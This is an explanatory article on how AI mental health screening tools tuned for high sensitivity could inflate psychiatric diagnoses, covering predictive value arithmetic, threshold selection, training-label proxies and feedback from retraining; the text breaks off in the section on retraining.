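# Diagnostic inflation from AI mental health screening tools that favour sensitivity

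## Screening, diagnosis and overdiagnosis: the basic terms

Diagnostic inflation is growth in diagnoses caused by wider or looser use of a diagnostic category rather than by more illness. Critics of psychiatry have worried about it for years, mostly because of the wording of diagnostic manuals. Artificial intelligence (AI) screening tools now raise the same concern. These tools use phone data, voices, chat messages or health records to estimate whether a person has a mental disorder, and developers who want to avoid missing sick people can tune them to flag anyone who might be ill. A program that flagged everyone would miss no one who is ill, but it would also flag everyone who is not. Whether such flags lead to more diagnoses depends partly on how doctors respond to them.

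The two most relevant kinds of tool here are digital phenotyping and AI triage. Digital phenotyping infers a person's mental state from data their devices collect, such as movement, sleep, typing and speech. AI triage software decides who gets an assessment, how urgently and from which service. It mostly sorts people who have already asked for help, whereas digital phenotyping can reach people who never have.

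Health services want both because the queues are long. In England, about 21,000 children and young people were waiting for an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) assessment in April 2019, and by the end of 2025 the figure was about 270,000, according to the interim report of the government-commissioned *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026). More than 254,000 people had an open autism referral at the end of 2025, according to Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis*, which cites the review's final report. The Department of Health and Social Care published the final report in October 2026. The report's summary says people grow more distressed as they wait because services hold back help until they have a diagnosis.

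Other people never join a waiting list. The interim report notes that recorded ADHD diagnoses are still below some estimates of how many people have the condition, and that older adults' difficulties can be mistaken for normal ageing or go unmentioned. Even Agarwal and Lang (2026), who oppose routine screening in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, accept that patients often keep depressive symptoms to themselves. Earlier recognition may also have lasting benefits. Vitiello, Mykletun and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge*, cite population data in which children diagnosed with ADHD early did better in education than those diagnosed in adolescence. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that early diagnosis helped, but it is a fair reason to care about missed cases.

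### How clinicians diagnose a mental disorder

Clinicians diagnose depression and ADHD by interviewing the person about their symptoms and history, sometimes asking relatives or teachers, and comparing what they learn with written criteria. They rely on these methods because no blood test or brain scan can diagnose either condition. Most of the criteria come from two manuals, the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD).

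The criteria took their present form around 1980, with the manual's third edition, DSM-III. *Situated Psychopathology* recounts that psychiatrists had previously drawn on a patient's biography, personality and relationships, often with the help of psychoanalytic theory, and that the resulting diagnoses were unreliable. DSM-III introduced a rule that a patient must have a minimum number of listed symptoms within a set period. For a major depressive episode, the current DSM requires five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and must not be explained by a drug or another medical condition. For ADHD, the difficulties must also appear in more than one setting, persist over time and go back to childhood.

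Almost every item in these rules is a matter of degree. Vitiello and colleagues point out that inattention, restlessness and autistic traits run through the whole population without a natural break, so someone has to decide how much is too much. Two careful clinicians can decide differently. In Norway, the rate of new ADHD diagnoses between 2011 and 2016 varied about tenfold across the catchment areas of 63 child and adolescent services, while ADHD symptoms among the children living there did not vary significantly. The services were free and worked under the same national guidelines. Vitiello and colleagues suggest that clinicians differed in how readily they interpreted behaviour as ADHD.

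This means researchers have no hard fact to check a screening tool against, so they settle for a reference standard, which is the assessment they compare the tool with. In psychiatry this is usually a structured clinical interview, with set questions covering each criterion. For example, *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder* (Zuithoff, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2010) compared the questionnaire answers of 1,338 people with the results of such an interview. The participants were recruited in the waiting rooms of seven Dutch general practices, regardless of why they had come. An interview is more thorough than a questionnaire, but it still depends on what people report about themselves and on where the manual sets the boundaries of each disorder.

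### What screening does, and the arithmetic behind it

Screening means testing people who have not come forward as ill to find those with a raised chance of a condition. The British government's guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares it to a sieve that most people pass through, while those who remain go on to further tests. Cancer screening looks for disease before symptoms appear. Thombs, Markham and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does depression screening in primary care improve mental health outcomes?* that depression screening instead aims to find people who already have symptoms but have not been recognised. In both cases, a positive result is a reason to investigate further, which may or may not lead to a diagnosis.

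Doctors most often use the PHQ-9 for this. It has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom of depression, and asks how often each has troubled the person over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". (The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about thoughts of death or self-harm.) Totals run from 0 to 27, and clinics usually treat 10 or more as positive. The questionnaire matches the DSM closely but not completely. For example, a parent with a new baby might score 3 for poor sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration. The total of 10 is a positive screen, but the parent does not have major depression under the DSM rule, because they have only four symptoms and neither low mood nor loss of interest is among them.

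Suppose a practice gives the PHQ-9 to 2,000 patients, 5% of whom have undiagnosed depression. Suppose the questionnaire correctly classifies 85% of the patients with depression and 85% of those without it, which is roughly its accuracy when compared with careful interviews.

| PHQ-9 result | Depressed | Not depressed | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more (flagged) | 85 | 285 | 370 |
| Below 10 (not flagged) | 15 | 1,615 | 1,630 |
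| All patients | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disorder, here 100 of 2,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the test flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the test does not flag, here 1,615 of 1,900, or 85%. The share flagged is the proportion of everyone tested who screen positive, here 370 of 2,000, or 18.5%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disorder, here 85 of 370, or about 23%. Thombs and colleagues get a similar result by assuming that 10% of patients have depression and that doctors already know about half of them. Almost 20% then screen positive, and more than three quarters of the positives are false.

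A test that is right 85% of the time in both groups can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because the groups differ so much in size. Fifteen per cent of 1,900 is far more than 85% of 100. As a formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above that gives 0.0425 ÷ (0.0425 + 0.1425), or 0.23.

PPV depends heavily on prevalence, and some disagreements about screening arise because writers assume different prevalences. Agarwal and Lang assume about 11% and get 9 true positives and 13 false ones per hundred patients, a PPV of around 41%. Their 11% includes patients whose doctors already know they are depressed. Screening cannot discover these cases, so the lower prevalence that gave a PPV of 23% is the better guide to what screening adds. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients were depressed,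 the same questionnaire with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 71%. A developer who tests a tool in such a clinic and then releases it to the general public should expect a much larger proportion of its positive results to be false.

The threshold is the score at or above which a tool flags a person. People chose the PHQ-9 threshold of 10, and it does not mark a natural boundary. A lower threshold would catch more of the depressed patients but also flag more patients who are not depressed.

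Papers on AI tools often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disorder than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC is useful for comparing two models on the same patients, but it does not depend on the threshold for flagging them. A clinic that flagged everyone who scored 5 or more on the PHQ-9 would flag far more patients than if it flagged only those who scored 20 or more, but the AUC would be the same. The AUC also does not account for prevalence, so an AUC of 0.90 is not enough on its own to work out how many healthy people a tool will flag.

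Thombs and colleagues note that general practitioners have to evaluate or refer everyone who screens positive. In the worked case, that means 370 assessments to find 85 depressed patients. Agarwal and Lang describe how a false positive can lead to more visits, evaluations, referrals and antidepressant prescriptions, and note that some patients go from a positive screen to medication. If every flagged patient got a long and careful interview, most of the 285 who are not depressed would leave without a diagnosis, but this is less likely in a 15-minute appointment.

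### False positives, misdiagnosis, overdiagnosis and wider definitions

People use the word "overdiagnosis" for many different problems. In the *Survey of public definitions of the term ‘overdiagnosis’ in the UK*, only 2.6% of adults gave a meaning even broadly consistent with the one its researchers considered correct. Arguments about psychiatry are especially muddled. Some people mean that doctors pick the wrong disorder, that the manuals have grown too broad, or that too many people take pills that do not help them. Others mean only that diagnosis rates have gone up since they were young, or that they dislike hearing unhappiness described in medical language. These complaints call for different evidence and remedies, so it helps to separate four things.

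A false positive is a test result that flags a person who does not meet the criteria for the disorder. A good follow-up assessment can correct the error, but may itself cause harm. *Screening is not always healthy* (Yong, Wong and Voo, 2022) gives the example of blood tests for prostate cancer. Among 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 who have the test over 13 years, about 240 get a false positive, and many then have a biopsy, which can cause pain, bleeding and infection. A biopsy examines tissue, whereas the follow-up in psychiatry is a conversation about much the same symptoms that the questionnaire covered, which probably makes a false positive harder to correct.

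A misdiagnosis occurs when a clinician gives someone a diagnosis whose criteria the person does not meet. A flag can lead to one if the clinician trusts it too much. Thombs and colleagues include people whose symptoms come from another health condition, such as a patient who is prescribed antidepressants when an underactive thyroid is making them tired, slow and low. The English review's interim report uses the word a little more narrowly, for a real difficulty attributed to the wrong condition. In both usages, the diagnosis is a mistake by the manual's rules, and a better assessment would have avoided it.

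Overdiagnosis is harder to grasp than a false positive because the diagnosis is correct. The person meets the criteria, but the diagnosis does them no good on balance because the condition would have caused little or no harm. Moynihan, Doust and Henry (2012), in *Preventing overdiagnosis*, give the narrow medical definition, in which people without symptoms are diagnosed with a disease that would never have caused them symptoms or early death. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* stresses that, at the time of diagnosis, doctors cannot tell such a case from one that would have turned out badly, so they manage them all alike. A careful interview can therefore correct a false positive but not overdiagnosis.

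The narrow definition does not fit psychiatry well, because nearly everyone who receives a psychiatric diagnosis has symptoms of some kind. Thombs and colleagues adapt it for depression to include people with mild symptoms that would subside on their own, who gain nothing from being diagnosed and treated in the meantime. Vitiello and colleagues define overdiagnosis as a diagnosis whose net effect is unfavourable. The English review's interim report uses the term for people whose level of difficulty may not require a formal label, or whom the label does not clearly help, but adds that their difficulties are real. A person described as overdiagnosed may therefore still be suffering, even if the diagnosis is of doubtful use.

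Widening a definition changes the diagnostic criteria. In 2010 experts lowered the diagnostic thresholds for gestational diabetes before it was clear that the change would improve outcomes. Yong and colleagues report that almost 1 in 5 pregnant women then qualified for the diagnosis. All of these women met the new criteria, so none was a false positive or a misdiagnosis. Whether they were overdiagnosed depends on whether the label and the extra monitoring benefited them. Moynihan and colleagues include shifting thresholds in a second, broader definition of overdiagnosis, which is one reason overdiagnosis and widened definitions are so often confused. In psychiatry, a definition can also widen without a formal revision if clinicians gradually apply the same written criteria to milder cases.

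Diagnostic inflation refers most directly to the widening of a diagnosis, either in the written criteria or only in how clinicians apply them. Misdiagnoses count as inflation when they result from a lower threshold for diagnosis, for instance when busy clinicians begin to treat a positive screen as sufficient. A false positive does not count if an assessment rules out the disorder, because no diagnosis results. Overdiagnosis overlaps with inflation but can occur without it. A screening programme might apply strict, unchanged criteria and still detect many short episodes of depression that would have ended before anyone noticed. Inflation can also occur without overdiagnosis, because a category might widen and the newly included people might benefit. The number of diagnoses rises without inflation when a tool finds people who already met the criteria but whom doctors had missed.

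A rise in diagnoses is therefore not enough to show overdiagnosis. Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that researchers need data on the benefits and harms of the diagnoses as well as incidence figures. *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics*, a review of first-time ADHD diagnoses in adults, likewise does not take the rise in diagnoses as evidence that false positives have increased. The English review's interim report found that the country lacks reliable data on how severe the difficulties of people newly diagnosed with ADHD are, so nobody can yet determine whether the threshold for diagnosis has changed. The final report, as quoted by Hits Radio, "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", though it also warns that the risk is growing.

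## Theory: how weighting missed cases changes who is flagged

Many AI screening tools estimate the probability that a person has a disorder. The right threshold for that probability depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Once someone assigns a number to each mistake, they can calculate the best threshold with simple algebra, and it can be very low.

### From costs to a threshold

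Call the probability of disorder p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a missed case C_FN. The costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness. Flagging is a mistake if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not flagging is a mistake if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

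p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 50% if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, but 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, if a missed case is 19 times as bad. At 5%, the tool should flag someone who is 94% likely to be healthy. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, give the example of a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10% risk, and so accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

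The harm of a missed case is easy to overstate. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) defines it as the difference in outcome between an ill person whom the test misses and one whom it finds. Untreated depression can do terrible harm, but only the part that detection would have prevented counts. If the people a tool finds then wait 18 months for help, or get treatment that does not work, the difference is small and the threshold for flagging should be higher. The harm of a false alarm is likewise the difference in outcome between a healthy person who is flagged and one who is not. Elkan shows that if this difference is zero or less, the best policy is to flag everyone.

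### How the preference gets into a model

A developer can make a tool favour sensitivity without specifying a cost ratio, for example by giving the ill people in the training data extra weight. Suppose 5 of every 100 people with a certain pattern of phone use are depressed. A model trained without weights will estimate their risk at about 5%. If the developer gives each depressed person a weight of 19, the five count as 95, which matches the 95 healthy people, and the model's estimate rises to 50%. In general, a weight of w multiplies the predicted odds by w, where the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). If the tool still flags people at a predicted risk of 50%, it now flags everyone whose real risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + w), which is the cost formula with w as the cost ratio.

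Developers often do the equivalent of weighting missed cases more heavily, for a technical reason. When a disorder is rare in the data, a model can be right most of the time by calling everyone healthy, so they duplicate the ill examples or discard healthy ones until the two groups are the same size. If 5% of people in the data are ill, this is equivalent to treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are ill, it is 99 times. The weight then depends on how rare the disorder is, which makes no sense as a judgement about harm.

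In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rebalancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The datasets concerned conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and sepsis, not mental disorders, but the mathematics is the same. Rebalancing almost never helped the models rank patients better, and it damaged their calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates of the disorder. In one dataset, 4% of 45,431 people had undiagnosed diabetes. Duplicating the diabetic cases left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its predicted odds about 22-fold, judging by the change in its calibration intercept, compared with the 24-fold rise the formula predicts. Some other models and rebalancing methods moved the estimates much less.

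Rebalancing is also unnecessary, because moving the threshold can change sensitivity and specificity in the same way. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data in which about 20% were. With a threshold of 50%, the ordinary models had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing the data raised sensitivity to around 70% and lowered specificity to the mid-70s, but so did keeping the original data and moving the threshold to 19%. In 2001, Elkan had already recommended moving the threshold. Doing so leaves the predicted probabilities intact, whereas rebalancing can inflate them, so that a clinician reads "50%" for a patient whose real risk is 5%. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular rebalancing technique, reports that none of the method papers in its collection measured calibration.

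A developer who knows the weight can often correct for it. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, describe a way to recover the real probabilities from a weighted model. The risk is that nobody makes this correction. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds are unreliable when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. For example, one team might balance its training data, multiplying the odds by 19, and a hospital might then apply a 5% threshold because it also thinks a missed case is 19 times worse than a false alarm. The preference for avoiding missed cases is then applied twice, and the tool flags anyone with a real risk above about 0.3%.

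Developers can also tune a tool to a score that rewards sensitivity. Machine learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision", and often combine them into an F-score:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, missed cases and false positives. F1 sets β to 1 and weights precision and recall equally. F2 sets β to 2 and gives more weight to recall. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends F2 for medical diagnosis when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm.

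Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, proved that maximising an F-score is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of missed cases and false alarms. If F* is the best score the tool can reach, a missed case has weight 1 + β² − F* and a false alarm has weight F*. For well-calibrated probabilities, the threshold for flagging someone is therefore F* ÷ (1 + β²), which can never be above 50% for F1 or 20% for F2. A worse tool has a lower F*, so it gets a lower threshold and flags people on weaker evidence. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that in the extreme case, a tool with no useful information gets its best F1 by flagging everyone.

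At a Chinese outpatient clinic, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for depression in tiny head movements on video (*Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*). Psychiatrists judged that 73 of the 98 patients had at least moderate depression. The software flagged 70 of the 73, but also 24 of the other 25. Its F1 score was 0.838. An ordinary questionnaire wrongly flagged only 14 of the 25, but its F1 was lower, at 0.813. When the researchers counted a patient as positive if either test was positive, they flagged about 97 of the 98 patients. They describe the resulting F1 of 0.847 as the best overall balance, although flagging all 98 without testing anyone would have scored 0.854.

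Other summary scores can hide the same failure. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), three models marked almost every call as at risk and had macro-F1 scores (the average of each group's F1) between 34 and 37 out of 100. Another model, used to detect high-risk calls, found none and scored 41.

The simplest method is to leave training unchanged and lower the threshold until the tool reaches a target sensitivity. Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang (2026), in *A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening*, wanted to identify at least 92% of depressed people using transcripts of their speech, so they set the threshold at a predicted probability of 17%. On 47 new transcripts, the model had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 57%. If it performed equally well among 1,000 people of whom 50 were depressed, it would flag 46 of them, along with about 409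 of the 950 people who were not depressed.

A threshold that suits one group may not suit another. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, researchers chose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity in their first sample. In a second sample of 45 people, that threshold flagged 31 of the 33 with symptoms and 9 of the 12 without. The wording of a language model's instructions can also affect who is flagged. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports that a "bullish" prompt gave GPT-5 near-perfect recall but an F1 of only 70.9% on Reddit posts.

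### What happens to 1,000 people

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have depression. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in people with and without depression, but the average is 1.5 standard deviations higher in those with it. The AUC is about 0.86, which would look respectable in a paper. The table shows the tool's results at different thresholds. The cost ratio is how many times worse a missed case must be than a false alarm for that threshold to be the right one.

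| How the developer sets the threshold | Lowest risk flagged | Cost ratio | Ill people flagged (of 50) | Healthy people flagged (of 950) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 50% | 1 | 6 | 3 | 64% |
| Best F1 | 19% | 4 | 20 | 40 | 34% |
| Best F2 | 9% | 10 | 31 | 114 | 22% |
| Missed case 19 times worse | 5% | 19 | 39 | 215 | 15% |
| 80% sensitivity | 4.4% | 22 | 40 | 242 | 14% |
| 95% sensitivity | 1.4% | 73 | 47.5 | 530 | 8% |
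| 99% sensitivity | 0.5% | 202 | 49.5 | 756 | 6% |

Developers move away from weighting missed cases and false alarms equally because the resulting tool, shown in the top row, misses 44 of 50 depressed people and is not much use for screening. But the number of false alarms for each extra case found rises steeply with sensitivity. Going from 80% to 95% sensitivity finds 7.5 more cases and flags about 287 more healthy people, or about 38 false alarms for each extra case. Going from 95% to 99% adds about 113 for each. The ill people who are still missed at high sensitivity have scores much like everyone else's, so the tool can only find them by also flagging healthy people with similar scores.

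For this tool, a target of 95% sensitivity is right only if a missed case is about 73 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thought the ratio was 19 should stop at 77% sensitivity. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which looks for ways to miss almost nobody, gives positive examples a weight of 1,000 in the standard methods it uses for comparison. In the example, that weight would flag about 922 of the 950 healthy people, compared with about 843 for the hospital that counted its 19-to-1 preference twice.

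A tool that separated the two groups better would produce fewer false positives at the same sensitivity. If the groups' mean scores were 2.5 standard deviations apart, the AUC would be about 0.96 and the tool could find 95% of cases with about 187 false positives instead of 530. Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves, so actual figures would differ.

In a study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the original tool's PPV at 95% sensitivity would be 63%, not 8%. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) warns developers not to treat the proportions in a case-control study, where researchers recruit the two groups separately, as the population prevalence.

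### Testing the same people every month

A waiting-room questionnaire tests a person once, but a phone can test them every month or even every day. Suppose a tool checks people monthly with a specificity of 95%, much better than any of the high-sensitivity settings above. If its errors are independent, the chance that a healthy person gets through the year without a flag is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%. The other 46%, about 437 of the 950 healthy people, get at least one false alarm. To keep the yearly figure at 5%, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.6% at each check.

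The errors are not independent from month to month. Someone who works nights, has chronic pain or naturally speaks slowly will give the software much the same data in March as in February. If the tool flagged exactly the same healthy people every month, the yearly figure would be only 5%, so the true figure is between 5% and 46%. For example, suppose one healthy person in ten has habits that resemble depression and is flagged in 41% of months, while the other nine are flagged in 1% of months. The average is still 5% a month, but only about 20% of healthy people are flagged during the year.

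This lower figure has a drawback, because the false alarms now fall on the same people. The one in ten would get nearly five flags each in a year. If all five have the same innocent cause, they are not much stronger evidence than one, though a doctor might reasonably think they are. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, make a similar point about using several AI models to grade the safety of chatbot conversations. Averaging the models' grades works when their errors are independent, but not when one model consistently misses the same failures.

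Repeated testing has an advantage because depression comes and goes, and a monthly check can catch an episode that began after the last appointment. A service could also require a lasting change from the person's usual pattern before acting, which would remove some false alarms but delay the response.

### When it is right to favour sensitivity

The usual defence of a low threshold is that someone will check the flags. *Speech Depression Screening via Multi-Scale Feature Enhancement and Emotion-Aware Contrastive Learning* argues that missed cases may delay further assessment, while clinical interviews can filter out false positives. This argument is good when the next step is cheap and harmless. Suppose everyone flagged by the 95% version of the example tool fills in a short questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and that the errors of the two tests are unrelated. About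 40 ill people and 80 healthy people would test positive on both. Using the tool alone at 80% sensitivity would find the same number of ill people but send 242 healthy people for assessment. In practice, the questionnaire would remove fewer false positives, because poor sleep or tiredness can raise a person's score on both tests.

Medicine has long separated the decision to investigate further from the decision to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived one probability threshold for doing a test and another for treating without one, based on the risks and benefits of each. A service can therefore ask follow-up questions readily while still being cautious about diagnosis, and the argument for sensitivity depends on keeping those two decisions separate.

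It is also right to accept many false alarms when a miss can be fatal. Keeman and Keeman compare a flag for a suicidal crisis to a smoke alarm, and call over-flagging "the safe direction for a triage screen". If the response is a phone call from a counsellor, hundreds of unnecessary calls may be justified to save one life. The balance is different if the same software triggers a police visit or a forced admission to hospital, because a false alarm then does more harm. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that emergency departments may want to detect every patient at risk of suicide, while outpatient clinics may accept some missed cases to reduce false alarms.

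Neither argument supports high sensitivity everywhere. *Passive Screening for Depressive Symptoms Using Daily Wrist Actigraphy and Deep Learning*, which used movement data from wristbands, suggests lower thresholds for screening whole populations and higher ones where resources are limited. But a country that screens its whole population may also have too few clinicians. In the worked example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% increases the number of people who need a follow-up from 282 to 577. If each of them needs a proper interview, the follow-ups will take up a lot of clinicians' time.

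People also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses the example of prostate screening, where a missed cancer may kill a man and a false positive can lead to treatment that leaves him impotent. Men weigh those outcomes differently, so no single ratio is right for all of them. The same must be true of depression, where one person would welcome a call from the surgery and another would dread having the flag on their record. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) recommends that future tools penalise missed cases more heavily and that clinical experts set the weights. Clinicians know a lot about untreated depression, but they may know less about what a false alarm is like for someone who never asked to be screened.

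The larger problem is that a developer can count missed cases without leaving the office, because the test data already show who was ill. The cost of a false alarm arises later and elsewhere: in a GP's appointment, in a healthy person's worry, or in a prescription they did not need. Few missed cases then becomes a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the real aim of better health. A developer who tunes the tool to that target alone is behaving as if false alarms cost nothing, and Elkan's result for that case is to flag everyone. A minimum specificity prevents that extreme, but it is still a guess about costs unless someone has measured them. (Net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from true positives, at least forces the developer to state the guess.)

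Some of those unmeasured harms are missed cases. The 295 extra follow-ups in the example take up appointments that other patients were waiting for, and some of those patients are ill. They may get worse or give up while they wait, but they do not appear in the tool's test data, so its sensitivity is still 95%.

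## Theory: how training labels and feedback could widen a disorder category

The false positives counted so far inflate diagnosis only if a clinician, a service or the flagged person accepts the flag, because a flag is not a diagnosis.

### From a flag to a diagnosis

Usually, the software flags a person, a GP or triage nurse decides to follow up on the flag, and a clinician then assesses the person against the criteria and decides whether to record a diagnosis.

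Automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's suggestion over one's own judgement, can weaken the assessment. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, mention a related problem, automation complacency, in which clinicians rely on a system too much because it has been right before. This seems likely to happen with depression. A flag prompts the doctor to ask about particular symptoms, and most people who are asked about tiredness, worry and bad sleep can report some. The doctor may also never discover a mistaken diagnosis, because a patient who was never depressed will probably seem well a few months later, which looks like recovery.

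Short appointments add to the problem. Vilhelmsson (2014), in *The Devil in the Details*, argues that diagnostic handbooks and brief tests let doctors choose a diagnosis quickly, without looking into the patient's wider situation. Doctors may also judge it more dangerous to leave an ill person untreated than to treat a healthy one. Developers build the same preference into a sensitive tool, so it may affect a diagnosis twice, first through the software and then through the doctor. Vilhelmsson's article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often this happens.

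A service can accept a screening tool's flag even if no doctor is convinced that the person has the disorder. If a clinic offers therapy only to people with a depression code, staff who want to help someone who is struggling have a reason to enter the code, and it may stay in that person's record for years.

An app can also send its result straight to the user. Someone who reads that their phone has detected signs of depression may start to see bad weeks as symptoms and describe them that way to a GP. A careful interview might not undo this, since it relies on the same person's account. Self-labelling doesn't affect official figures until a clinician agrees, but it can widen the everyday meaning of "depression" well before then.

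### Labels that stand in for a diagnosis

The widening can also begin before anyone uses the tool. Developers train a model on labels, which mark each person in the data as ill or healthy. Labels from structured interviews are expensive, so many developers use a proxy, such as a questionnaire score, a diagnosis someone has declared online or a billing code.

The best evidence on questionnaire scores comes from *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), which pooled the individual records of 9,242 people from 44 studies. Everyone had completed both the PHQ-9 and a structured clinical interview based on the DSM. While 24.6% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, only 12.1% had major depression based on the interview.

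The gap was widest where depression was rare. On average, the questionnaire figure was 3.8 times as high as the interview figure where prevalence by interview was below 10%, but only 1.3 times as high where it was 20% or more. False positives would produce this pattern, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove that prevalence caused it. Almost all the participants were patients in healthcare settings, where physical illness can push scores up, so the gap may be different among ordinary phone users.

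Suppose a developer labels everyone with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depressed and builds a model that predicts those labels perfectly. Measured against those labels, its sensitivity, specificity and AUC will all be 100%. In the practice of 2,000 patients, it will flag 370 people, of whom 85 have depression. Testing the model against the same labels cannot reveal its errors, because the labels contain them too.

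Raising the cut-off only partly corrects the prevalence estimate. Levis and colleagues found that a cut-off of 14 gave almost the right prevalence overall, but the figure was wrong by at least a quarter in more than half of the individual studies. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* reports a similar result for a questionnaire used in pregnancy and after birth. A cut-off of 9 gave a prevalence of 27.8%, and a cut-off of 14 gave 9.0%, which matched the interviews overall but not consistently in individual studies.

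A proxy can misclassify many individuals even when its overall prevalence estimate is about right. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports a German survey of 4,483 adults in which researchers scored the PHQ-9 with a stricter rule based on the DSM's symptom count. The prevalence was 2.7%, compared with 3.9% from interviews, and interviews confirmed depression in only 54.5% of the people the questionnaire classified as depressed. A model trained on those labels would miss some ill people and learn from many wrongly labelled examples.

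Some of the mislabelled training examples come from people with a different problem. Kohrt, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?*, compare the PHQ-9 to a thermometer, since anxiety, post-traumatic stress, anaemia and an underactive thyroid can all raise the score. They also point out that researchers often use a high score to decide whether a health worker has missed a case. This exaggerates how many cases health workers miss, which strengthens the argument for more sensitive tools.

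The real shortfall is still large. Kohrt and colleagues cite an estimate that primary care in low- and middle-income countries accurately diagnoses fewer than one in ten people with mental health conditions. If only half as many people were ill as estimated, primary care would still be accurately diagnosing fewer than one in five. Brett Thombs, who worked on the PHQ-9 analysis, told PsychiatryOnline that many people cannot get the care they need and that "we don't need to exaggerate estimates of prevalence to make that clear."

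Declared diagnoses have other faults as training labels. A researcher can search social media for sentences like "I was diagnosed with depression" and compare the people who wrote them with everyone else. Some of those people may have diagnosed themselves with an online quiz, and some of the comparison group are ill but have never posted about it. A model trained on these labels may partly detect how people write once they identify with a diagnosis. If more people with mild problems start to identify with it, the label will include milder cases, and the next model trained on it will too.

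Billing codes at least record a clinician's decision, but they also reflect the diagnostic habits of the clinic that entered them. For example, a model trained on codes from the Norwegian area with the most ADHD diagnoses would apply that area's low threshold wherever it was used.

Better labels would not answer Van Oosterzee's objection in *AI and mental health* (2025) that the DSM categories are themselves flawed, because each one covers very different patients and predicts little about how they will fare. Van Oosterzee seems right that a model trained to reproduce these categories can never be more valid than the clinician's judgement, and that high accuracy does not show that a category is sound. The further conclusion that such models will bring patients no real benefit is harder to accept, because a tool that only matched a good clinician could still help people who never see one.

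### Retraining on the tool's own results

A tool's flags can also end up in its training data. Suppose 50 of a practice's 1,000 patients have depression and their doctors have already diagnosed all 50. A tool with a specificity of 85% flags about 142 of the other 950. If clinicians wrongly confirm one in ten of those, they add about 14 diagnoses, and the records now list 64 people with depression even though nobody else has become ill. The developer then retrains the tool on these records, which label the 14 as having depression.

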